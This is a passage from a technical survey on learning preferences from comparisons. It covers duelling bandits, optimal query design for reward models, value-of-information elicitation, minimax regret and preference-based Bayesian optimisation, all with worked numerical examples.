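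No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret below order $\sqrt{dT}$. Saha proved this by showing that a good duelling algorithm can also solve the ordinary linear bandit problem, in which each option returns a noisy numerical reward. When the algorithm picks two options, we play both and report the one with the higher reward as the winner. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, each option wins with exactly its Bradley–Terry probability. The known lower limit for linear bandits therefore applies to duels. It still applies if the learner can show more than two options and see which one the person picks.

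A second algorithm by Saha achieves this order up to logarithmic factors. It sorts duels into stages so that the results within a stage remain independent, which allows narrower intervals whose factor $\eta$ does not grow with $\sqrt d$. The difference matters when there are many features. With ten features and a million rounds, $d\sqrt T$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 3,200. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, they are 4.1 million and 64,000. Saha's scaling limits the shortfall to 2 per round, so even showing the worst option every time would give a regret of at most 2 million, which is less than 4.1 million.

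In simulations with ten features and 50 options, both algorithms had lower regret than RUCB and a version of Self-Sparring that treats the options as unrelated. The two algorithms' regret hardly changed as the number of options grew. The simpler rule fell behind the staged algorithm as the number of features increased. Saha generated the answers from the same linear model that the algorithms assume, so these tests confirm the benefit of using features only for cases where the features determine utility.

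### Answers that are almost certain

The matrix $V$ weights every duel equally, but a duel with a predictable result gives little information. The exact version, the Fisher information, weights each term $z z^\top$ by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first option wins.

| Utility difference | Chance that the better option wins | Weight $p(1-p)$ | Compared with an even duel |
|---|---|---|---|
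| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 18% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 3% |

An uneven duel can be more informative than an even one, because $z z^\top$ grows with the square of the feature difference. If only one weight is unknown, increasing the difference between the two options increases the information until the better one wins about 92% of the time. Beyond that point, the information falls because the growing predictability of the answer outweighs the effect of the larger difference.

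Regret bounds usually allow for the worst case by dividing by $\kappa$, the smallest slope of the logistic curve that the learner might encounter. That slope equals $p(1-p)$, where $p is the probability that one option beats the other, so it shrinks almost exponentially as utility differences grow. In Saha's setting, $\kappa$ can be as low as 0.018, which multiplies the regret bound by about 57. The length of the staged algorithm's starting phase depends on $1/\kappa^4$. With ten features and this value of $\kappa$, that phase must last more than 100 billion duels before the guarantee takes effect. Some of Saha's simulations lasted only 1,500 rounds, so the guarantee does not apply to the good results there.

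### Climbing towards better options

A learner can also search a continuous space without estimating utilities. Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, which Yue and Joachims introduced along with the duelling bandit problem, keeps one current point $w$, such as the weights in a search engine's ranking formula. Each round, it picks a random direction $u$ and compares $w$ with the nearby point $w + \delta u$. If the new point wins, $w$ moves a much shorter distance in that direction; otherwise it stays where it is. A single duel is weak evidence, but points with higher utility win slightly more often, so on average $w$ moves toward higher utility.

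If the trial step, of length $\delta$, is too short, the two points are so similar that the answers are almost random, but a step that is too long shows users worse options and makes the estimate of the slope less accurate. The regret bound has one term proportional to $d\sqrt T/\delta$ and another proportional to $\delta T$. Choosing $\delta$ to balance them gives regret of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$. With ten features and a million rounds, that is about 100,000, compared with 3,200 for $\sqrt{dT}$.

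In exchange, utility only has to be smooth and strictly concave, so it curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. It does not have to be a weighted sum of features. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, reduced the regret to order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ with a different descent method, but under stronger conditions on the curvature. Saha thinks such conditions are often impractical for real preferences.

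Yue and Joachims tested their method on Microsoft search data with 367 features per document, using simulated users and ten million comparisons. The final ranker scored about 0.596 on a standard scale of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.612 for a conventional method that learned from relevance labels on individual documents. The simulation broke several of the theory's assumptions, since a small change in the weights can suddenly reorder the results. Updating the ranker only after every 100 searches made almost no difference, which is useful for a company that can change its search engine only once a day.

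### Choosing among policies

A search engine might have ten candidate rankings for each search and a vast number of policies for choosing among them based on the user and the search terms. Dudík and colleagues used each duel between two rankings as evidence about all the policies that would have picked either one, instead of treating every policy as an arm.

Their first algorithm is a form of Sparring between two copies of Exp4.P, an ordinary bandit algorithm for policies. With $K$ rankings and a set $\Pi$ of policies, the regret against the best policy is of order

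$$\sqrt{K T \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten rankings, $2^{100}$ policies, a million rounds and $\delta$ at 5%, this is about 27,000, ignoring constants. The bound requires no utilities or features and holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. But the algorithm has to store a weight for every policy, and $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$.

Two other algorithms avoid the storage problem by using a classification program. The program takes the loss of each ranking in each past context and finds the policy with the lowest total loss. The algorithms first duel random pairs of rankings, then call the program repeatedly to compute an approximate von Neumann winner, here a lottery over policies. In the same example, finding a lottery that wins at least 45% of the time against any policy takes about 720,000 duels, again ignoring constants. The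 main obstacle is computation, since even the faster algorithm may call the program about 720 billion times. The regret also rises to order $T^{2/3}$. A later algorithm achieves the optimal rate in polynomial time if a regression program can learn the preference probabilities.

### Planning queries in advance

Labelling projects often send out many comparisons at once. They can plan them with experimental design, the branch of statistics that decides which measurements to take. Let $\lambda_z$ be the share of queries that go to pairs with feature difference $z$, and let $M(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z z z^\top$ be the resulting information per query. Two classical criteria are

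$$\text{D-optimal: } \max_\lambda \; \log\det M(\lambda), \qquad \text{G-optimal: } \min_\lambda \max_z \; \|z\|_{M(\lambda)^{-1}}$$

D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region likely to contain the true weights, while G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair. When answers follow a logistic model, each term in $M(\lambda)$ can also be weighted by $p(1-p)$, which the learner has to estimate.

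Adding one duel multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + \|z\|^2_{V^{-1}}$. Without the logistic weights, a learner that picks queries one at a time to maximise the determinant therefore always picks the most uncertain pair. In the café example, another duel over strength would multiply the determinant by 1.01, one over sweetness by 1.25, and one over both by 1.26.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) used optimal design to choose which lists of answers to show people on a limited budget, so that the results would help rank all the other lists. The allocation is fixed in advance, which is convenient when many people work in parallel, but the project cannot redirect its queries once some answers have become clear.

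### Wide intervals and unsettled answers

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both criteria are wrong for learning preferences, because they depend only on the width of each confidence interval and not on its location. Learning which of two responses people prefer requires only the sign of the utility difference, which is settled once the interval excludes zero, however wide the interval is.

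Suppose a learner can ask about three pairs of responses:

| Pair | Estimated utility difference | Confidence interval | Confidence width | Width minus size of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A rule based only on width would select pair A, although its whole interval lies above zero. Uncertainty sampling, a common method that selects the pair whose estimate is closest to zero, would select B, whose interval is much narrower but leaves open which response is better. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimate from the width, which gives the distance by which the interval extends across zero. It selects C, where this distance is largest.

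Zhao and Jun's objection does not apply to Saha's rule. If two options are both plausible winners, each could still beat the other, so the interval for their difference must include zero. But Saha's rule is meant only to find the best option, while Zhao and Jun want the correct preference for every pair in the dataset.

For this goal, they divide the uncertainty about each pair by its true utility difference:

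$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda} \max_{z} \; \frac{\|z\|_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{|z^\top\theta^*|}$$

Here $H$ is the information matrix with the logistic weights. Close pairs have small denominators, so the design reduces their uncertainty the most. Since $\theta^*$ is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it using a G-optimal design. It then works in rounds, removing pairs whose sign is settled and planning new queries for the rest. At the end, it repeats all the queries from these rounds and fits the final model to the new answers, because the confidence formula is valid only if the answers used in the fit did not influence the choice of queries.

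With high probability, the algorithm gets every preference right. The main term in the number of labels is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors, where $\rho^*$ is the square of the smallest value that the design can achieve. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound for all algorithms and showed that $\rho^*$ is at most $1/(8\kappa_B)$ times the bound's main term, where $\kappa_B$ is the logistic slope at the largest true utility difference. This factor is about 3 if the largest difference is 3, and about 19 if it is 5.

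The benefit is clearest when one question is much harder than the others. Suppose there are $d = 100$ unrelated questions, one with a utility difference of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the rest with a difference of 1. A rule based on width selects all the questions about equally often until the hard one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ labels. The greedy rule stops selecting the easy questions once they are settled, and needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2 = 200$ labels. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

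Half of those 200 labels go to the hard question, where a wrong answer would lose only a tenth as much utility as a wrong answer to any of the others. This makes sense if every preference matters equally, but it wastes labels if the aim is to choose a good response and the close pair consists of two poor ones. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should also rank the inferior responses correctly.

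One test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. A small language model, Gemma 2, supplied fixed features, and each method chose batches of 50 comparisons for fitting the weights. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. In a second test, the fitted models were used to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule's picks scored higher on average than those of every other method, but its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

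Zhao and Jun tested the full-design algorithm only on artificial data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. It settled more preferences than the other methods after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because almost all its queries were about the 40 hard pairs, which all depended on similar features. The version they tested collected 75 labels before its main rounds, whereas the theorem would require roughly 6 million for an error probability of 5%.

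## When is a question about preferences worth asking?

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule concentrates questions on pairs of nearly equal options. Someone with a single decision to make often doesn't need to know which option in such a pair is better. In preference elicitation, a question's value is how much its answer is likely to improve that decision.

### Measuring utility with gambles

The classical method is the standard gamble, which goes back to the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe how doctors use it. The analyst gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome $x$ in between, the person chooses between having $x$ for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability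 $p$ and the worst otherwise. The analyst varies $p$ until the person is indifferent, and then

$$u(x) = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

In a standard gamble, a patient with a disabling condition might imagine a pill that cures it with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death. If the patient is indifferent between taking the pill and living with the condition when $p$ is 90%, living with the condition has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and being cured is 1. Because the stated probabilities set the unit of utility, the standard gamble, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, works even for someone who always gives consistent answers.

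The method is laborious because each outcome needs a series of gambles. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which is where the series ends. The result also depends on the order in which the analyst tries the probabilities.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on multiattribute decisions showed how to reduce the work by dividing outcomes into attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, give the simplest form:

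$$u(x) = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, v_i(x_i)$$

Here $v_i$ rates the levels of attribute $i$ from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of that attribute. The analyst finds $v_i$ by asking about gambles that vary only attribute $i$, and finds the weights by asking about a few gambles over complete outcomes. With ten attributes of five levels each, there are almost ten million outcomes, but the analyst needs only 30 intermediate ratings and ten weights. The formula fails when attributes interact, as when two goods are valuable only together. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore use a more general model that adds up utilities for small, overlapping groups of attributes.

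### Stopping early

Even 40 careful measurements are too many for most conversations. Chajewska and colleagues started from a prior over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. They asked questions only until they could recommend a decision with a small expected loss, rather than trying to measure the whole utility function.

Their application was prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome. A woman can have one of two tests or neither, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raises it more. The outcomes combine five attributes in 108 ways, though some combinations are impossible or very unlikely. Doctors had often used one utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. But the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about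 having a child with Down's syndrome.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It finds the strategy $s^*$ with the highest expected utility under its current beliefs.
2. It draws many possible utility functions from those beliefs and estimates the expected loss from stopping now:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Bigl[\max_{s} EU(s,u) - EU(s^*,u)\Bigr]$$

3. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, it recommends $s^*$ and stops.
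4. Otherwise, it asks the standard gamble question whose answer is worth most to the decision, and updates its beliefs.

Each answer shows only whether a utility is above or below $p$, and the algorithm may then ask about a different outcome instead of pursuing the same one to the point of indifference. Although $p$ can take any value, the best one is always where two strategies have the same expected utility, so the algorithm has only a limited number of values to check.

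Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women. They used four fifths of the records to form the prior and the rest as test cases. The ranges below cover different maternal ages, and the losses are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
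| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The questions were also easy to answer. On average, the first question used a probability 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference. But the answers came from the records, so the test did not include the mistakes real patients would make.

### Value and information

The worth of a question in step 4 is its expected value of information, or EVOI. Let $P(r)$ be the probability of answer $r$ under current beliefs, and let $x$ range over the available decisions. Then

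$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r)\, \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x) \mid r] \;-\; \max_{x} \mathbb{E}[u(x)]$$

The first term is the expected utility of deciding after the answer, and the second is the expected utility of deciding now. EVOI is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the answer. It is in units of utility, so the decision-maker can compare it with the utility lost by asking.

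Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the utility function, whether or not this affects the decision. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $P(w)$ is the probability of utility function $w$, and $P_r$ is the updated belief after answer $r$,

$$H(P) = -\sum_{w} P(w)\log_2 P(w), \qquad \mathrm{IG}(q) = H(P) - \sum_{r} P(r)\, H(P_r)$$

The two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders. Suppose a travel agent has to book one of four holidays for a customer, who has one of three utility functions:

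| Utility function | Probability | Beach | City | Cruise | Camping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Without asking anything, the agent should book the beach, which has an expected utility of 8.4. If the customer always answers correctly, only two of the six possible comparisons reveal anything:

| Question | Information gain | Best booking after the answer | EVOI |
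|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise or camping? | 0.97 bits | Beach, whatever the answer | 0 |
| Beach or city? | 0.72 bits | Whichever the customer chose | 1.2 |

A customer who prefers the cruise must have the first utility function, so the agent books the beach. A customer who prefers camping has the second with probability two thirds and the third with probability one third. The beach is then worth 7.3 on average and the city 5.3, so the agent still books the beach. The other question is less informative, but one time in five it raises the customer's utility from 2 to 8.

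Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, object to information gain because often only a small part of what a system could learn about someone is relevant to the recommendation. Information gain is still useful when the system does not yet know which decisions it will face. For example, if the beach and the city might sell out, it helps to know whether the customer prefers the cruise or camping. Information gain is also often easier to compute.

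### Questions that help only in combination

A system that chooses one question at a time can conclude that no question is worth asking, even when a series would be. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. Six form a circle, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, with each neighbouring pair equally likely. The two liked outcomes have a utility of about 0.95 and the other four about 0.05. Six risky decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. A seventh decision guarantees the remaining outcome, a safe one worth about 0.75.

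| What the system knows | Expected utility of the best risky decision | Expected utility of the safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| The user dislikes outcome 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The user likes outcome 6 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| The user likes outcomes 5 and 6 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

No single standard gamble question can change the decision, so every such question has an EVOI of zero and the one-step method makes the safe choice immediately. But with accurate answers, two or three questions are enough to identify the pair. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the total penalty averages about 0.05, while the questions raise expected utility by 0.20.

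Ranking questions by information gain would not reliably solve the problem. Asking whether the user likes outcome 6 yields 0.92 bits. Asking whether the safe outcome is worth more or less than 0.75 yields a full bit, but the answer would barely affect the decision.

Boutilier instead treated the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of acting in stages without seeing the true state. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each stage, the system either asks a question $q$ at cost $c(q)$ or makes a decision $d$, which ends the process. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value of holding beliefs $P$ is

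$$V(P) = \max\Bigl\{\, \max_d EU(d,P),\;\; \max_q \Bigl[-c(q) + \sum_r P(r)\, V(P_r)\Bigr] \Bigr\}$$

One-step EVOI replaces the $V$ on the right with the value of deciding immediately. The full equation includes the value of questions that could follow, so the first question's value includes the benefit of making the second one useful.

This equation is very hard to solve because the beliefs are probability distributions over a continuous space, and there is a different question for every probability in every gamble. Each noisy answer can double the number of pieces needed to describe the beliefs, so there can be up to 1,024 pieces after ten answers. Boutilier approximated the value function by training it on simulated beliefs. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the training took 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. Choosing a question afterwards took a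 few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was rough, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

### Recommending and asking with the same set

Many shopping sites show several products at once. The customer may buy one, and the site also learns something about the customer's tastes from the choice. A good selection to buy from might seem a poor question about those tastes, since it contains only products the site already expects the customer to like.

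*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) showed that this conflict disappears under fairly general conditions. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, summarise the result along with a version that needs no prior. They give a set $S$ of options two values:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{x \in S} u(x)\Bigr], \qquad \mathrm{EPU}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x \text{ chosen})\, \max_{y} \mathbb{E}[u(y) \mid x \text{ chosen}]$$

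A set of options has one value as a recommendation, when the customer takes the best option in it, and another as a question, when the system observes the customer's choice and can then recommend any option. For the cruise and camping, these values are 2.6 and 8.4. For the beach and the city, both are 9.6, the highest possible for a pair.

The proof compares asking about a set with offering another set built from the possible answers. Let $y_x$ be the system's best recommendation after answer $x$ to a question $S$, and let $T(S)$ be the set of all these recommendations. If the system asks about $S$, the customer gets the $y_x$ that matches the answer. If it offers $T(S)$ instead, the customer can take whichever $y_x$ is best, which is at least as good. So $\mathrm{EUS}(T(S)) \ge \mathrm{EPU}(S)$, and no question is worth more than the best recommendation set. Asking about that set is worth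 at least as much as recommending it, because the system can always recommend what the customer has just chosen. The best set to recommend is therefore also the best set to ask about.

The result requires that the customer picks the best option and that only that option counts. The café owner faced a conflict because the value of a serving was the mean value of its two cups. If the customer drank only the preferred cup, serving A with B would be best for both purposes. Weak regret follows the same principle, since a duel incurs no regret if either arm is the winner.

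The best set usually differs from the list of options with the highest expected utilities. Suppose the agent adds a second beach resort that every customer values 0.1 less than the first. The two resorts then have the highest expected utilities, but offering both is worth only 8.4, the same as offering the first alone.

Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, proved that no question with $k$ possible answers has a higher EVOI than the best question of the form "which of these $k$ options is best?" The theorem covers only the next question. Questions of this form also solve the problem in Boutilier's example, where the system could ask the user to choose between a risky decision and the safe one. With accurate answers, there is a one in six chance that this reveals a gain of 0.20, so the question is worth 0.033, which exceeds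 the 0.02 penalty for asking. If answers are accurate and some option might be better than the current favourite, comparing the two always has a positive EVOI.

Comparisons between single options are no longer sufficient when the system can ask several questions. Suppose there are four options, and the customer might rank them in any order. Two comparisons between single options can rule out only two of the four. The system can always find the best option with two questions if it first asks which of two pairs contains it, then compares the two options in that pair. But Cohn and colleagues point out that people would struggle to answer questions about sets unless the sets were familiar categories.

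### Noisy choices and large catalogues

If customers sometimes pick the wrong option with a small fixed probability, the theorem still holds for sets of up to $k$ options. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question. A customer choosing between two options whose utilities differ by $z$ picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^z)$, for an expected loss of

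$$\frac{z}{1+e^{z}}$$

The expected loss from mistaken answers is never more than 0.28, which it reaches when the better option wins about 78% of the time. Mistakes matter little when the options differ by less than this, and are rare when they differ by more. The best pair chosen as if there were no noise is therefore within 0.28 of the best question. A loss of 0.28 is small if the options differ by ten units of utility, but serious if they differ by half a unit.

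The theorem also makes questions easier to find, because the value of a set as a recommendation is simpler to compute than its EVOI. A greedy method can build the set one option at a time, each time adding the one that raises this value the most. The value has diminishing returns: the more options the set already contains, the less a new one adds. For utilities that are never negative, this guarantees that the greedy set is worth at least

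$$1 - \Bigl(\frac{k-1}{k}\Bigr)^{k}$$

of the best set. That is 75% for pairs and never less than 63%. The percentage applies to total utility, which makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. In the holiday example, 75% of 9.6 is 7.2, less than the 8.4 that the beach provides without any question.

Suppose a customer is equally likely to want only option A or only option B, worth 1 to the right customer and 0 to the other, while a compromise C is worth 0.51 to both. The greedy method picks C first and then adds A or B, say A. This set is worth 0.755, while A and B together are worth 1. But if the customer picks C over A, the system knows that B is the right choice. Replacing each option with the best recommendation after the customer chooses it, as in the proof, turns the greedy set into the best one. Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration repeats this replacement until the set stops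 changing. It has no guarantee of finding the best set, but it was the fastest method in their tests:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search by value as a question | 30 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Exact search by value as a recommendation | 7 minutes | 2 days |
| Greedy | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, simplified the beliefs as well as the search. They gave each attribute weight its own normal distribution, ignoring correlations between weights, and updated these distributions with formulas from TrueSkill, a system for rating players in team games. To estimate the loss from missing a better option, they assumed the current favourite's utility equals its average, which gives a formula that can be computed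 directly.

They also required every comparison to include the current favourite. For a catalogue of 506 houses, this reduces the number of pairs to evaluate from 127,765 to 505, and it hardly affected the quality of recommendations in their simulations. The simulated customers followed a Bradley–Terry model with an added option to express indifference. This differed from the response model used for the updates, so the test allowed for some error in that model.

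Checking every item is still slow for a catalogue of millions. Vendrov and colleagues let the attributes of the products in a question vary continuously, as if any combination were for sale. They adjust these imaginary products by gradient ascent to increase the EVOI, then replace each one with the nearest real product. The same technique can generate questions that mention only a few attributes, which is useful when a voice assistant has to read them aloud.

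These methods all need a prior and a model of how people answer. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) instead trains neural networks on records of past conversations. The networks use the questions and answers so far to predict the user's next answer and how much the user would value a recommendation made now. These are the two quantities in the EVOI formula, so the system doesn't have to compute updated beliefs.

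Martin and colleagues tested this on film and music data, with yes-or-no questions about genres or tags. The learned predictions led to recommendations as good as or better than those from Bayesian updating, and usually took less time. The researchers also searched several questions ahead. An exhaustive search found better questions than one that sampled promising sequences, but looking beyond the next question was practical only for the dataset with 18 genres. The users were simulated, and the training conversations consisted of random questions. A real company's records would cover fewer kinds of question, which could make the predictions less reliable for questions it has rarely asked.

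### Elicitation without a prior

Another group of methods keeps a list of constraints instead of probabilities. Let $W$ be the set of utility functions consistent with the answers so far. The maximum regret of an option is the most the user could lose by taking it instead of the best one, and the minimax-regret choice makes this worst case as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(W) = \min_{x} \max_{w \in W} \max_{y}\, \bigl[u(y;w) - u(x;w)\bigr]$$

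Suppose a shopper would pay between £0 and £100 for a better laptop screen and between £0 and £160 for a bigger battery. A shop sells a basic model, one with the better screen for £60 more, and one with the bigger battery for £150 more. The basic model has a maximum regret of £40, because the shopper might value the better screen at £100 and could have had it for £60. The maximum regret is £70 for the screen model and £190 for the battery model, so the shop should recommend the basic one.

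A common rule is to ask next for a comparison between the current recommendation and the option that could beat it by the most. Here the shop would ask the shopper to choose between the basic and screen models, which reveals whether the screen is worth £60. If it is, the shop should recommend the screen model, and otherwise the basic one. The maximum regret is £10 in either case, because the battery could still be worth £160.

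Polyhedral conjoint analysis starts from the same constraints but chooses questions differently. In conjoint analysis, market researchers show people products with different attributes and use their choices to work out what each attribute is worth. Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester developed the polyhedral version in the early 2000s. With two attributes, the values still possible form a polygon, and each answer cuts part of it away along a straight line. With more, they form a many-sided solid called a polyhedron. The method uses a point near the centre of this shape as its estimate of the attribute values. It then picks a question whose answer will cut the shape close to that point, at right angles to its longest direction. This removes about half of what remains and keeps the shape compact.

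For the laptop shopper, the possible values form a rectangle 100 wide and 160 long. The method therefore asks about the battery first, with two otherwise identical laptops that differ by £80 in price:

| Question | Share of the rectangle left | Maximum regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | £40 |
| Is the battery worth £80? | 50% | £40 |
| Is the screen worth £60? | 40% if yes, 60% if no | £10 |

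The question about the battery removes more possibilities but does not help the shopper choose a laptop. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, raise this objection to methods that shrink the polyhedron for its own sake. The objection applies when the products on sale are fixed. A manufacturer that is still deciding which laptops to make and what to charge needs to know what the battery is worth, so the battery question is a good one to ask.

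Choosing questions by their effect on regret can cause elicitation to stall. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared three rules on a simulated bidding problem with 27 possible decisions and utilities between 0 and 1. The most cautious rule asks the question with the largest guaranteed improvement. It stalled after at most five questions, with an average maximum regret of 0.8, because every remaining question had one answer that would not reduce maximum regret. A second rule averages the improvements from "yes" and "no". It often stalled too, because it chose questions whose helpful answer was impossible, and maximum regret was still 0.18 after 40 questions.

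The third rule weights the two answers by their probabilities, assuming that all utilities within the current limits are equally likely. It cannot stall while the maximum regret is above zero. On average, it brought the maximum regret below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. The probabilities only affect which questions the system asks, so if they are wrong, it may need more questions, but its guarantee remains valid.

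### Averages and guarantees

Supporters of minimax regret object that a Bayesian system depends on a prior that may be hard to obtain or simply wrong. Even with a good prior, a few people can get bad results when the average loss is low. In the prenatal tests, the looser threshold kept the average loss at or below 0.04, but the largest loss was 0.28. For a medical decision, a doctor might reasonably ask more questions to rule out such a case.

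Bayesians reply that guarding against unlikely utility functions wastes questions. In Wang and Boutilier's bidding problem, the recommended decision was within 0.1 of the best on average after five questions, but the system needed up to 20 to guarantee it. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) do not favour either approach. Both approaches assume that people have a utility function before the first question, although people may construct their preferences as they answer.

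Mistaken answers are a greater problem for minimax regret, because one mistake can permanently exclude the person's true utility function. Suppose the laptop shopper values the better screen at £100 but mistakenly picks the basic model when asked to compare the two. The system then recommends the basic model and reports a maximum regret of £10, but the shopper loses £40. A Bayesian system that allows for mistakes would only lower the probability of the higher value, so later answers could still correct the error.

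## How can a design be optimised from comparisons alone?

Most of the elicitation methods above recommend something from a fixed list. An artist adjusting the surface of a computer-generated object, or an engineer tuning a robot, can instead choose any combination of a few continuous settings. Utility is rarely a weighted sum of such settings. For example, more syrup improves a coffee up to a point and then spoils it. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings when only a few tests are practical and the shape of the utility function is unknown.

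In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, every test returns a number, such as the yield of a chemical process. The prior is a Gaussian process, which treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normal. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at two points, which usually falls as the points get further apart. After each test, exact formulas give an updated mean and uncertainty for every point, including untested ones. An acquisition function turns these into a score for each point, and the algorithm tests the highest-scoring point next.

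With comparisons, the updated beliefs no longer follow a normal distribution, so the exact formulas do not apply. A duel also never reveals the utility of either design, so there is no "best value observed so far", which many acquisition functions require.

### Inferring a utility function from duels

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, solved the first problem with an approximation. They gave the utility function $f$ a Gaussian process prior and assumed that people answer as in Thurstone's Case V. Each impression has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, so

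$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)-f(y)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. To update the beliefs, they first found the most probable utilities for the items compared so far. These minimise

$$S(\mathbf f) = -\sum_k \ln \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac12\, \mathbf f^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf f$$

Here $\mathbf f$ lists the utilities, $z_k$ is the fraction in the previous formula for the winner and loser of duel $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix given by the kernel. The first term penalises utilities that make the answers unlikely. The second penalises utilities that are implausible under the prior, such as very different values for nearly identical designs. Chu and Ghahramani proved that $S$ is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

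The second step, the Laplace approximation, replaces the true distribution with a normal one that is centred on the minimum of $S$ and narrow in directions where $S$ curves steeply. The usual formulas then work again, so the model can predict the result of a duel between any two designs. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, but extra duels between the same items add little to it.

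Suppose the café owner wants to know how much syrup to put in an iced coffee, between 0 and 10 grams. Every amount starts with a mean utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between utilities is 0.80 for drinks 2 grams apart and 0.41 for drinks 4 grams apart, and $\sqrt2\,\sigma = 1$. After a customer prefers 4 grams to 8, the estimated utility rises to 0.32 for 4 grams and falls to −0.32 for 8. It also rises to 0.36 for 2 grams, which nobody has tasted, because that drink is similar to the winner and further from the loser than the winner is.

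The standard deviation of the winner's utility falls only from 1 to 0.95, whereas one numerical score with the same noise would have reduced it to 0.58. Repeating the duel indefinitely would reveal the exact difference in utility between the two drinks, but the standard deviation would still be 0.84, because comparisons do not reveal the level of utility.

### Looking for an improvement

Computer graphics programs control the look of a material with settings such as "specularity", which artists often adjust by trial and error. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, built a tool that shows two images and asks which is better. They argued that the tool needs an accurate model only near the best material, and that learning the whole utility function would waste the artist's time. One image is therefore the current favourite. The other maximises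 the expected improvement:

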